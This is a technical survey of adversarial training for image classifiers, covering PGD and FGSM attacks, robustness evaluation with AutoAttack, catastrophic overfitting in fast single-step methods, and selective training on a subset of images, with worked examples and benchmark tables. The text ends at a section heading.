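# The Limits of Standard Adversarial Training for Image Classifiers, and the Proposed Remedies

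## Standard adversarial training and what it treats uniformly

Adversarial training is a method of making a machine-learning model withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly and deliberately to cause an error. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier can label nearly every ordinary photograph in a test set correctly and still fail on altered copies that look the same to a person. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda, some up and some down, by the smallest amount that an 8-bit image file can record. The network then labelled the picture a gibbon.

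Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the products. If an attacker moves each of $n$ values by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction helps, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$. Each value changes only a little, but the total effect grows with the number of values, and even a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

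### Threat models and the min-max objective

A defence is designed to resist only a stated set of changes to an image, called the threat model. The threat model consists of a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, which caps it. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. For small colour images the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, so every colour value of every pixel may change by up to about 3% of its range. The budget has to be small enough that people do not notice the change and the picture still shows the same thing, so *SORA* (2026), a paper on training attacks that need less computation, uses only 3/255 in its experiments on greyscale tissue images.

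Even within these budgets, attacks can reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to zero. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a network in the normal way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 95.09% of the unaltered test images correctly. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 57.86% at a budget of 1/255, 8.94% at 2/255 and 0.00% at 8/255.

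The choice of norm matters as much as the size of the budget. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the $\ell_\infty$ limit, gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the $\ell_2$ budget but is about sixteen times the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other, so a defence against one need not work against the other.

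Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of a robust classifier as a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $(x,y)$ for an image and its correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of the data and $\delta$ for the perturbation. $L$ is the loss, a number that rises as the network gives the correct class less probability. The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the permitted perturbation that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses weights that keep this worst loss low. If the worst loss is low enough, no attack inside the threat model can succeed. For a deep network, though, nobody can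 solve the inner problem exactly, so the strength of this guarantee depends on how closely the attack used in training approximates the maximum.

*Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, by Bai, Luo and colleagues, traces the min-max idea behind adversarial training to game-theoretic work from 2004 and 2005, and credits others with earlier min-max versions for neural networks. Mądry and colleagues added a strong attack for the inner problem that was practical to compute, and their version became the standard one.

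### One training step

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

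$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ resets any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Standard adversarial training applies PGD to a batch of images, commonly 128, in this order:

1. Add a random starting perturbation to each image, with every value picked uniformly between −8/255 and +8/255.
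2. Run ten PGD steps of 2/255 on each image, with the network's weights fixed and the total change never above 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the resulting images, with their original labels, and update the weights once. The unaltered images play no part in the update.

Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10. The experiments in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) used ten, which has stayed common. *Robust Alignment* (2026), for example, lists ten steps of 2/255 among its usual settings. Ten steps of this size cover up to 20/255, enough to cross the 16/255-wide permitted interval from any starting point. Seven cover at most 14/255, so they can fall short.

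The third step needs some justification, because it updates the weights while holding the attack fixed. Mądry and colleagues appealed to Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a downhill direction for the outer problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for their networks, because the loss has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around a single test image, and it reached nearly the same loss every time. One random start per image is therefore enough in each epoch (pass through the training data), with a new start in the next.

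### An example with two pixels

A linear classifier with weights (3, −2) and no bias term scores a two-pixel image with brightness values 0.50 and 0.70. A positive score means class A, the correct class for this image. The score is 3 × 0.50 − 2 × 0.70 = +0.10, so the classifier is right.

To lower the score, an attacker darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. Moving each by the full budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, gives (0.469, 0.731). The score drops by the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, (8/255) × 5 ≈ 0.157, to about −0.057, so the picture is misclassified. A budget of about 5.1/255 would bring the score to zero, so at 4/255 no attack could cause an error on this picture.

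For a linear classifier, FGSM finds this worst case in one step, and PGD reaches it too. Suppose PGD's random start shifts the first pixel by +3/255 and the second by −5/255, which raises the score to about 0.17. The first pixel reaches its lower limit after six steps, and the second reaches its upper limit after seven. The last three steps change nothing, because the projection returns the picture to the same corner.

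Training then updates the weights on the attacked picture, using the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, and a learning rate of 0.1. One update moves the weights to about (3.02, −1.96) and raises the attacked picture's score from −0.057 to −0.018. A second update raises the score to +0.020, after which no change within 8/255 can fool the classifier on this picture.

### What "uniform" means

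The random draw at the start of the attack only decides where the search begins. Training on uniformly random noise without a search is a different procedure and a poor defence. In the two-pixel example, noise within 8/255 raises the score as often as it lowers it, and only about 7% of draws cause an error. Noise becomes even weaker relative to an attack as the number of pixels grows, because random changes mostly cancel while an attacker's changes add up. For a linear classifier with 3,072 weights of equal size, the worst-case shift in the score is 96 times the standard deviation of the shift from uniform noise.

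Goodfellow and colleagues ran this comparison on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25. Their network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples after ordinary training and 90.4% after training with uniform noise. Training on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples reduced the error to 17.9%, although FGSM is a one-step attack and multi-step attacks are a harder test. They described adversarial training as mining for hard examples among the noisy inputs.

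Hou and Liu use "uniform" for something else again, a budget picked at random from a list during training. Criticism of standard adversarial training is about its equal treatment of images, and a slightly more general objective makes that visible:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i), \qquad \delta_i \text{ from } K_i \text{ steps of PGD inside } \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon_i$$

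Standard adversarial training attacks every image with the same norm ($p=\infty$), budget ($\epsilon_i=8/255$) and step count ($K_i=10$), and gives every image the same weight $w_i$. These settings stay fixed throughout training.

There is a reasonable case for training with the same budget for every image. It leaves little to tune, and it matches the usual test, which also uses one budget for every image. Hou and Liu trained separate networks at five budgets, and at each test budget the most accurate network was nearly always the one trained at that budget.

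The same attack can raise the loss more on one picture than on another, however. A second picture, (0.90, 0.35), scores +2.0 on the two-pixel classifier. The 8/255 attack lowers both pictures' scores by 0.157, but the second is still classified correctly by a wide margin, and its loss rises by only 0.02, against 0.08 for the first. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for linear classifiers in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They showed that an attack widens the difference in loss gradient between an image near the decision boundary (the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes) and one far from it, provided that the budget is below the average of the two images' distances to the boundary.

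### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack. An image should count towards robust accuracy only if no permitted perturbation causes an error, but checking that is intractable, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images the classifier still gets right, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy that a stronger attack may lower. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

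The bound can be very loose when a network has no useful gradients for an attack to follow, a defect called gradient masking. Multiplying the weights of the two-pixel classifier by 10,000 changes neither its decisions nor the adversarial example at (0.469, 0.731). But the score of the original picture becomes +1,000, so the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 and the computed gradient to exactly 0. PGD started from the original picture then doesn't move, and the classifier looks robust.

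Gradient masking happens in practice. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks for voting data in which rounding produces zero gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on a form of masking. They broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not rely on masking. The 2018 paper's warning signs of masking include a one-step attack that succeeds more often than a multi-step one, and an attack that fails on some images even with no limit on the perturbation.

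The common safeguard is AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that need no tuning. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the network's outputs. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%.

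RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by AutoAttack. It excludes networks that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop at test time, because standard attacks on them are unreliable. The network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy on RobustBench, a little below the figure they reported. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, 98 of them in the main category, CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Those 98 average 53.44% robust accuracy, and the best has 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy.

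Most experiments use a few datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 64 × 64 images in 200. ImageNet has about 1.3 million larger training photographs in 1,000 classes. Training on it takes much more computation, and its usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is 4/255. The usual networks are ResNet-18, with 18 layers and about 11 million weights, and the larger WideResNets, which are named by depth and width. WideResNet-28-10, for example, has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design. Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the dataset, network and budget. When Hou and Liu applied standard adversarial training to ResNet-18 at 8/255, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 43.10% on CIFAR-10 and 20.10% on CIFAR-100.

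Leaderboard figures also cover only the norm and budget of the test. Athalye and colleagues noted that training on $\ell_\infty$ examples alone gives limited protection under other norms. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing tool, puts the worst-case gap across norms at 23.5 percentage points on average for ten models. The other constants have costs of their own:

| What stays the same | Limitation |
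|---|---|
| Every image faces an attack in every epoch | Training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training (Bai and colleagues) |
| One norm | Much weaker protection against changes that other norms measure (*Auto-ART*) |
| One budget | Lower clean accuracy, and poor robustness at larger budgets (Hou and Liu) |
| One step count | Strong attacks push some training images far across the decision boundary (Bai and colleagues) |
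| Equal weights | The network memorises the labels of hard examples, and robust accuracy on test images falls (Lee and colleagues) |
| Same attack strength from first epoch to last | Full-strength examples do not always suit a network early in training (Bai and colleagues) |

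## The cost of attacking every image, and cheaper attacks

Standard adversarial training is slow because it runs an attack before every weight update. With batches of 128 images, an epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 391 updates, so 100 epochs take 39,100. A ten-step attack adds 391,000 steps, each requiring a forward and backward pass on a batch.

### Counting the passes

A forward pass computes the network's outputs and the loss for a batch. A backward pass then computes gradients layer by layer, from the loss back towards the image. At each layer it can compute the gradient with respect to the layer's input, its weights, or both, and each gradient takes roughly as much computation as the layer's forward step. A weight update needs both gradients. Ordinary training therefore takes about as much computation per batch as three forward passes, one for the forward pass itself and two for the backward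 pass.

An attack needs only the gradient with respect to the image, so one attack step takes about as much compute as two forward passes. $K$ attack steps plus the weight update take about as much as $2K+3$ forward passes. For $K=10$ that is 23, or about 7.7 times the compute of ordinary training.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the equivalent of 27 forward passes per iteration, 9 times the computation of ordinary training. Their count differs because their loss, TRADES, compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of each image. It includes 20 passes for the ten attack steps, one forward pass on the clean images to guide the attack, two forward passes for the loss, and a final backward pass counted as four because it covers both versions of every image. *SORA* lists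 11 forward and 11 backward passes for ten-step training, against one of each for ordinary training. That ratio of 11 treats the attack's backward passes as if they took as much computation as the weight update's, though they take less.

| Training | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost in forward passes | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One-step attack | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1.7 |
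| Two-step attack | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2.3 |
| Ten-step attack | 11 | 11 | 23 | 7.7 |
| Ten-step attack, TRADES loss | 13 | 11 | 27 | 9 |

Attacking only some of the images would reduce this computation, and that approach is covered in the next section. The methods below still attack every image but use less computation on each.

### Two early shortcuts

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used the fact that a single backward pass can deliver the gradient for the image along with the gradient for the weights. The addition costs almost nothing, because the two gradients share most of their terms in the chain rule, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains. The method, "free" adversarial training, processes a batch like this:

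1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the batch with its current perturbation.
2. Update the weights with one gradient, and move the perturbation by a full FGSM step with the other.
3. Repeat on the same batch $m$ times, then carry the perturbation over to the next batch.

Dividing the number of epochs by $m$ keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. The drawbacks are that each attack step uses a gradient computed before the latest weight update, and that the network trains on the same images $m$ times in a row.

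Shafahi and colleagues reported robustness comparable to PGD training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at 7 to 30 times the speed of other strong methods. They also trained an ImageNet classifier in two days on four graphics processors, and it reached 40% accuracy under PGD attacks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of attacks built with robust models, still used their method to train its networks. Another 2019 method, You Only Propagate Once, is based on the observation that when the weights are fixed, the perturbation interacts directly with only the network's first layer. It reuses the gradient at that layer's output for several attack steps, which avoids most of the full passes through the network.

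Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, objected that free training was still slow, needing more than 200 epochs and over ten hours on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training takes minutes. They replaced the multi-step attack with a single FGSM step from a random start and clipped the result to the budget. By the count above, an iteration then takes 1.7 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

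The random start also changes what the network trains on. Plain FGSM changes every value by the full budget. With a random start and a single step as long as the budget, about half of the values change by the full budget and the rest by amounts spread evenly between zero and the budget, so the average change is three quarters of the budget. This variety matters for the failure that most later research has studied.

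### Catastrophic overfitting

Networks trained with single-step attacks can undergo catastrophic overfitting, in which they lose all robustness to multi-step attacks within one epoch while their accuracy under the single-step attack rises sharply. In *SORA*'s experiments, random-start FGSM training of a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10 produced networks that correctly classified 92.10% of FGSM-attacked test images, compared with 84.12% of clean ones, but only 0.06% of images attacked with ten-step PGD.

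Tests at other budgets show how narrow such a network's defence is. In *SORA*, a network trained with plain FGSM at 8/255 scored 38.17% against FGSM at 3/255, 91.33% at 5/255 and 58.07% at 9/255, but stayed below 0.2% against PGD throughout. *SORA* calls this epsilon overfitting, in which the network keeps the loss low at particular distances from the image and leaves the space in between undefended.

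The collapse appears to come without warning when training is checked only once per epoch. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved the weights every 100 batches. All three runs collapsed in epochs 19 to 21. Between one saved copy and the next, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the 200 to 300 batches before the drop, the direction of the training attack gradually turned away from that of PGD, with their cosine similarity falling from 0.79 to 0.32.

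After the drop, the network kept 86% accuracy against a three-step PGD attack, but a ten-step attack broke it. This is gradient masking, and it makes weak multi-step attacks a poor way to check for the problem.

Pan also tracked 1,000 validation images individually. About 16% of the initially robust ones lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median, and these tended to be images whose correct class had only a small lead over the runner-up. Images lost robustness in a similar order in a second, independently trained network (rank correlation 0.48). The collapse therefore reaches the whole dataset but starts with the images closest to being misclassified.

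### Explanations and the repairs they suggest

FGSM finds the worst perturbation in one step only if the loss changes linearly within the budget, as it does for the two-pixel classifier. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $p$ its sign and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. Along the FGSM direction, the loss is approximately

$$L(x+\alpha p)\approx L(x)+\alpha\|g\|_1-\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 c,\qquad c=-p^{\top}Hp$$

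If $c$ is positive, the loss peaks at $\alpha^*=\|g\|_1/c$ and returns to its starting value at $2\alpha^*$. If the peak is at 3/255, a full step of 8/255 produces an image with a lower loss than the original, and the network never trains on the harmful perturbations near 3/255 that PGD's small steps would have found.

One group of repairs keeps the loss close to linear. Gradient alignment, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, adds a term to the training loss that encourages similar gradients at an image and at a randomly shifted copy of it. The term slows training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) measured 5,612 seconds for a CIFAR-10 run with gradient alignment, against 1,902 seconds for random-start FGSM. A later method, ELLE, penalises departures from linearity with less computation.

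N-FGSM, introduced in 2022, is a simpler repair that uses more noise. It usually adds starting noise of up to twice the budget and does not clip the result. The change to a pixel value can then range from one budget against the attack direction to three budgets along it, which makes it hard for a network to fit one particular distance.

Images whose loss falls under attack, as in the 3/255 example, are called abnormal adversarial examples. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, argues that training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them, and proposes a penalty that suppresses them. They are doubtful as the original cause of the collapse, though, because when *SORA* tracked several indicators during a collapse, the share of abnormal examples rose only after FGSM and PGD accuracy had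 diverged.

Other work looks for the cause in what the network has learnt. Lin describes "pseudo-robust shortcuts", ways of resisting the training attack without becoming robust, and disrupts them by perturbing the weights of different layers during training. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network respond to a trigger pattern in its input. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can carry information about that label, which a network can learn to use.

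Zhao and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from adding a loss term that pushes each perturbation's direction away from the running average for its class, which should remove any pattern the class has in common. Ordinary random-start training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ended at 0.00% accuracy under ten-step PGD, and training with the term ended at 33.99%. AutoAttack still reduced accuracy to 14.76%, so the term prevented the collapse without producing a strong defence. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images helped only briefly, so they also propose a penalty on weights that are far from their layer's average.

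Pan explains the collapse by the path the weights take during training. Training software often keeps a moving average of the weights, which at the usual decay of 0.9995 reflects roughly the last 2,000 batches, or about five epochs of CIFAR-10. In Pan's runs, the network with averaged weights held 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD while the one with current weights collapsed. Pan then evaluated networks along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole line, but after the collapse, robustness fell by 69% to 77% between the averaged weights and the current ones. Because the loss barely changes, further training does little to reverse the collapse. The proposed repair is to copy the averaged weights back when robustness drops.

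These explanations are largely compatible. The curvature account describes the loss around an image, the backdoor account describes what the network uses to keep that loss low, and the drift account describes how the weights get there. The practical difference is that regularisers and noise act throughout training and may reduce accuracy or add computation even in runs without a problem, whereas a guard acts only after a problem has begun.

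### SORA: a step size that follows the curvature

*SORA* estimates the best step from gradients that training already computes. The attack supplies $g$, and the weight update's backward pass, extended to the image, supplies the gradient $g'$ at the attacked image. If the loss is linear, $p^{\top}g'/\|g\|_1$ equals 1, and it falls as the loss curves over. The method keeps a running average $v$ of this ratio and sets the step for the next batch to

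$$\alpha^*=\min\Big(2\epsilon,\;\frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)\qquad (v<1)$$

At 8/255, the limit of $2\epsilon$ applies until $v$ falls below about 0.68. The actual step for each colour value is then a random number between 0 and $\alpha^*$. A related quantity, the cosine similarity of the two gradients, can give early warning. In one run of plain FGSM training, it began to fall at about batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged.

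The experiments compare *SORA* with other methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, two subsets of ImageNet and two sets of medical images, using one fixed group of settings. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, *SORA* reached 43.83% accuracy under AutoAttack over three runs, compared with 43.95% for N-FGSM and 46.15% for ten-step PGD training. *SORA* outperformed N-FGSM on PathMNIST, one of the medical sets, where it reached 35.54% and N-FGSM collapsed to 1.90%.

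Halving N-FGSM's usual step size raises its PathMNIST score under ten-step PGD to 37.08%, but lowers its CIFAR-10 score from 48.73% to 39.84%. The argument for *SORA* is that a method is no longer fast if it needs several trial runs on each new dataset.

The claim that the method matches or beats every fast method everywhere is too strong. On Tiny-ImageNet with a WideResNet-28, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.31%, compared with 16.58% for N-FGSM, although its clean accuracy was six points higher. In an ablation on PathMNIST, removing the adaptive step reduced accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random step for each value reduced it only to 45.35%. Curvature therefore explains the gain better than variety in perturbation size does.

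### A guard that resets the weights

Pan's method combines strong but unstable training with a safety check. The training attack takes one step from a random starting point. The loss adds two penalties on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images, one for each image and one for the whole batch. Computing these penalties requires a third forward pass.

After every epoch, the guard measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images, which the training protocol already does to choose the final network. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value, the guard replaces the current weights with the averaged ones. Pan chose 8 because accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs over 600 epochs, but dipped by at least 9.6 in the first bad epoch of every observed collapse.

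Pan trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs at 8/255. Without the guard, two of four runs collapsed and ended near 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the other two averaged 50.67%. With the guard, none of the four runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.45%.

The four runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the guard intervened in only one of them. That run does show that the reset works. When it was repeated with a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, it was identical through epoch 18, but it reset one epoch later, to an average that had already deteriorated, and ended at 7.94%. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are still consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

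The guard also needs a good average to return to. With plain FGSM training, where the average drifts too, it reached only 38.34%. It can also miss failures, as in one collapsed run where accuracy on the held-out images stayed high while robustness on the test set fell.

### Fast methods under one protocol

Published results for fast methods are hard to compare because networks, training lengths and data differ. Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty methods in a single codebase. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, three times each for 100 epochs, without extra data. In every run they used label smoothing, which gives the wrong classes a small share of each training label, and kept the version of the network that did best under PGD on held-out images. Pan's guarded method later followed the same protocol, so its results fit in the same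 table. The table also includes NuAT, which penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs across a batch, and LIET, which limits the label information in the perturbation.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-10 training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 | 7,027 |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.33 | 21.44 | 17.04 | 6,954 |
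| Guarded method (Pan) | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 | about 3,800 |
| NuAT | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 | 2,937 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 | 2,605 |
| Gradient alignment | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 | 5,612 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 | 1,941 |
| "Free" training | 44.34 | 21.76 | 13.51 | 1,979 |
| Random-start FGSM | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 | 1,902 |
| ELLE | 32.46 | 21.21 | 18.81 | 2,943 |

The accuracy columns give percentages under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass multi-step training, but this depends largely on which multi-step row they are compared with. Weight averaging adds about six points to PGD training on CIFAR-10, and the single-step methods use it too. LIET and NuAT are about half a point behind PGD training with averaging on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET leads it by 0.11 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

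Averages also hide instability. ELLE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 25 points across runs. NuAT's loss penalty, one of the best on CIFAR-10, fails badly on the harder datasets. Plain FGSM training, which is not in the table, scores 37.28% on CIFAR-10 despite its tendency to collapse, because the protocol keeps the best version of the network instead of the last.

### The remaining gap to multi-step training

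On the standard small datasets, Pan's method roughly matches averaged PGD training in robust accuracy and takes about half the time. It is 0.04 points behind on CIFAR-10 and slightly ahead on the other two datasets. Pan tuned the weights of the two penalties separately for each dataset, in small sweeps scored with AutoAttack, so some of the 0.25-point lead on CIFAR-100 may come from that tuning. The fastest methods take little more than a quarter of the time but score two to seven points lower on CIFAR-10.

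The gap is wider in *SORA*'s comparison, which includes less familiar data. Single-step training was about two points behind ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 with both PreActResNet-18 and WideResNet-28. On PathMNIST it was 15 points behind, at 35.54% against 50.70%. Two-step PGD training, which needs one more forward and backward pass than single-step training, reached 40.84% there without any special safeguard. For a dataset on which nobody has tuned a fast method, a second attack step may be the better use of computation.

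Neither comparison tests fast methods at the largest scale, where saving computation matters most. Training Bartoldson and colleagues' record-setting 2024 model took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations and used ten-step attacks throughout.

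## Choosing which images to attack

Single-step methods make the attack on each image cheaper. Selective adversarial training keeps the full ten-step attack but runs it on fewer images. Each batch goes through three stages:

1. Give every image a score that estimates how much attacking it would improve robustness.
2. Run PGD on the images with the highest scores, commonly 20% to 50% of the batch.
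3. Update the weights once, using the attacked versions of those images and the unaltered versions of the rest.

If $A$ is the set of attacked images in a batch of size $B$, and $C$ is the set left clean, the training loss is

$$\frac{1}{B}\Big[\sum_{i\in A} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)+\lambda\sum_{j\in C} L(\theta, x_j, y_j)\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the clean images count.

Attacking only some of the images speeds up training by less than the share of attacked images suggests. A training iteration with a ten-step attack takes 23 forward passes, 20 for the attack and 3 for the weight update. Attacking a fifth of the batch cuts the 20 to 4, so the total falls to 7 and training runs at most 3.3 times as fast. Scoring the images takes additional compute, and a rule that needs more than 16 forward passes per batch for scoring makes training slower than attacking every image.

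### Ways to score an image

A network's raw output for class $k$ is its logit $f_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $p_k$. With $y$ as the correct class, the common scores are these:

| Score | Definition | Images that get priority |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | $-\ln p_y$ | Those whose correct class gets little probability |
| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ | Those with probability spread over several classes |
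| Logit margin | $f_y-\max_{j\neq y} f_j$ | Those with a margin close to zero |
| Gradient match | Cosine similarity between the image's weight gradient and the batch average | Those that pull the weights the same way as the batch |
| Local stability | $\lVert f(x)-f(T(x))\rVert_2 \,/\, (\lVert x-T(x)\rVert_2+\eta)$ | Those whose logits change most when a random edit $T$ alters the image |

In the last row, $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

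The same image can rank very differently under different scores. For example, a three-class network might produce logits of 8, 0 and 0 for a photograph wrongly labelled as the second class. Its loss is about 8, which ranks it near the top, but its entropy is about 0.006, which ranks it near the bottom. Its margin is −8, so a rule that favours margins near zero would not select it.

The scores also differ in how much computation they need. Loss, entropy and margin all come from one forward pass. Gradient matching needs a separate gradient for every image. ResNet-18 has 11 million weights, so a batch of 128 images requires 1.4 billion numbers per update.

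### Robustness spreads to images that nobody attacked

Leaving some images clean would be a poor idea if a network learnt robustness separately for each class. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*. They trained ResNet-18 on all ten CIFAR-10 classes but attacked the images of only one, using seven-step PGD and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

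After ordinary training, such a network classifies almost no images correctly under AutoAttack. Training that attacked only cat images gave it 37.8% robust accuracy on the other nine classes. Attacking only car images gave 17.1%, the lowest of the ten single-class results.

Visual similarity does not explain the difference. Attacking cars during training gave 35% robust accuracy on trucks, whereas attacking birds gave 56%. Attacking animal classes made other classes more robust than attacking vehicles did, and an ordinary network's predictions also have higher entropy on animals. The budget matters as well. Attacking cats gave 58.0% robust accuracy on the other classes at a budget of 0.25, but only 12.0% at 1.0.

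Losch and colleagues then ranked individual images by their entropy, averaged over the epochs of an ordinary training run. They attacked only a fixed share of the images, the hardest ones, for 200 epochs, and kept the version of the network that did best under AutoAttack on held-out images. Robust accuracy was 52.1% when they attacked 10% of the training set, 63.3% at 30%, 66.3% at 50% and 69.0% at 100%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.9% when they attacked 10% of the images to 89.2% when they attacked all of them.

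Attacking half the images therefore recovered most of the robustness, but it reduces computation by only about a quarter. Full training with seven attack steps takes 17 forward passes per batch. Attacking half the images takes 10, and the entropy ranking requires an ordinary training run of the same length, which adds 3.

The ranking was also largely unnecessary. Attacking randomly chosen images worked about as well as attacking the hardest ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, while attacking the easiest images worked much worse. Two other measures of difficulty gave similar results to entropy. With half of CIFAR-100 attacked, robust accuracy was 38.0% with entropy and 38.1% and 38.8% with the other two. Losch and colleagues conjecture that variety among the attacked images matters more than their closeness to the decision boundary.

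Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, attacking only the hardest 10% of images left the network with 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a failure that resembles catastrophic overfitting. Attacks with more and smaller steps reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Attacking random or easy subsets of the same size did not cause this collapse.

Fewer attacked images are enough when the network serves as a starting point for another task. Losch and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, froze it, and trained a small new classifier on top for CIFAR-10. Attacking 30% of the CIFAR-100 images transferred nearly as much robustness as full adversarial training, provided that the loss gave the attacked images extra weight.

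### Choosing by margin or gradient

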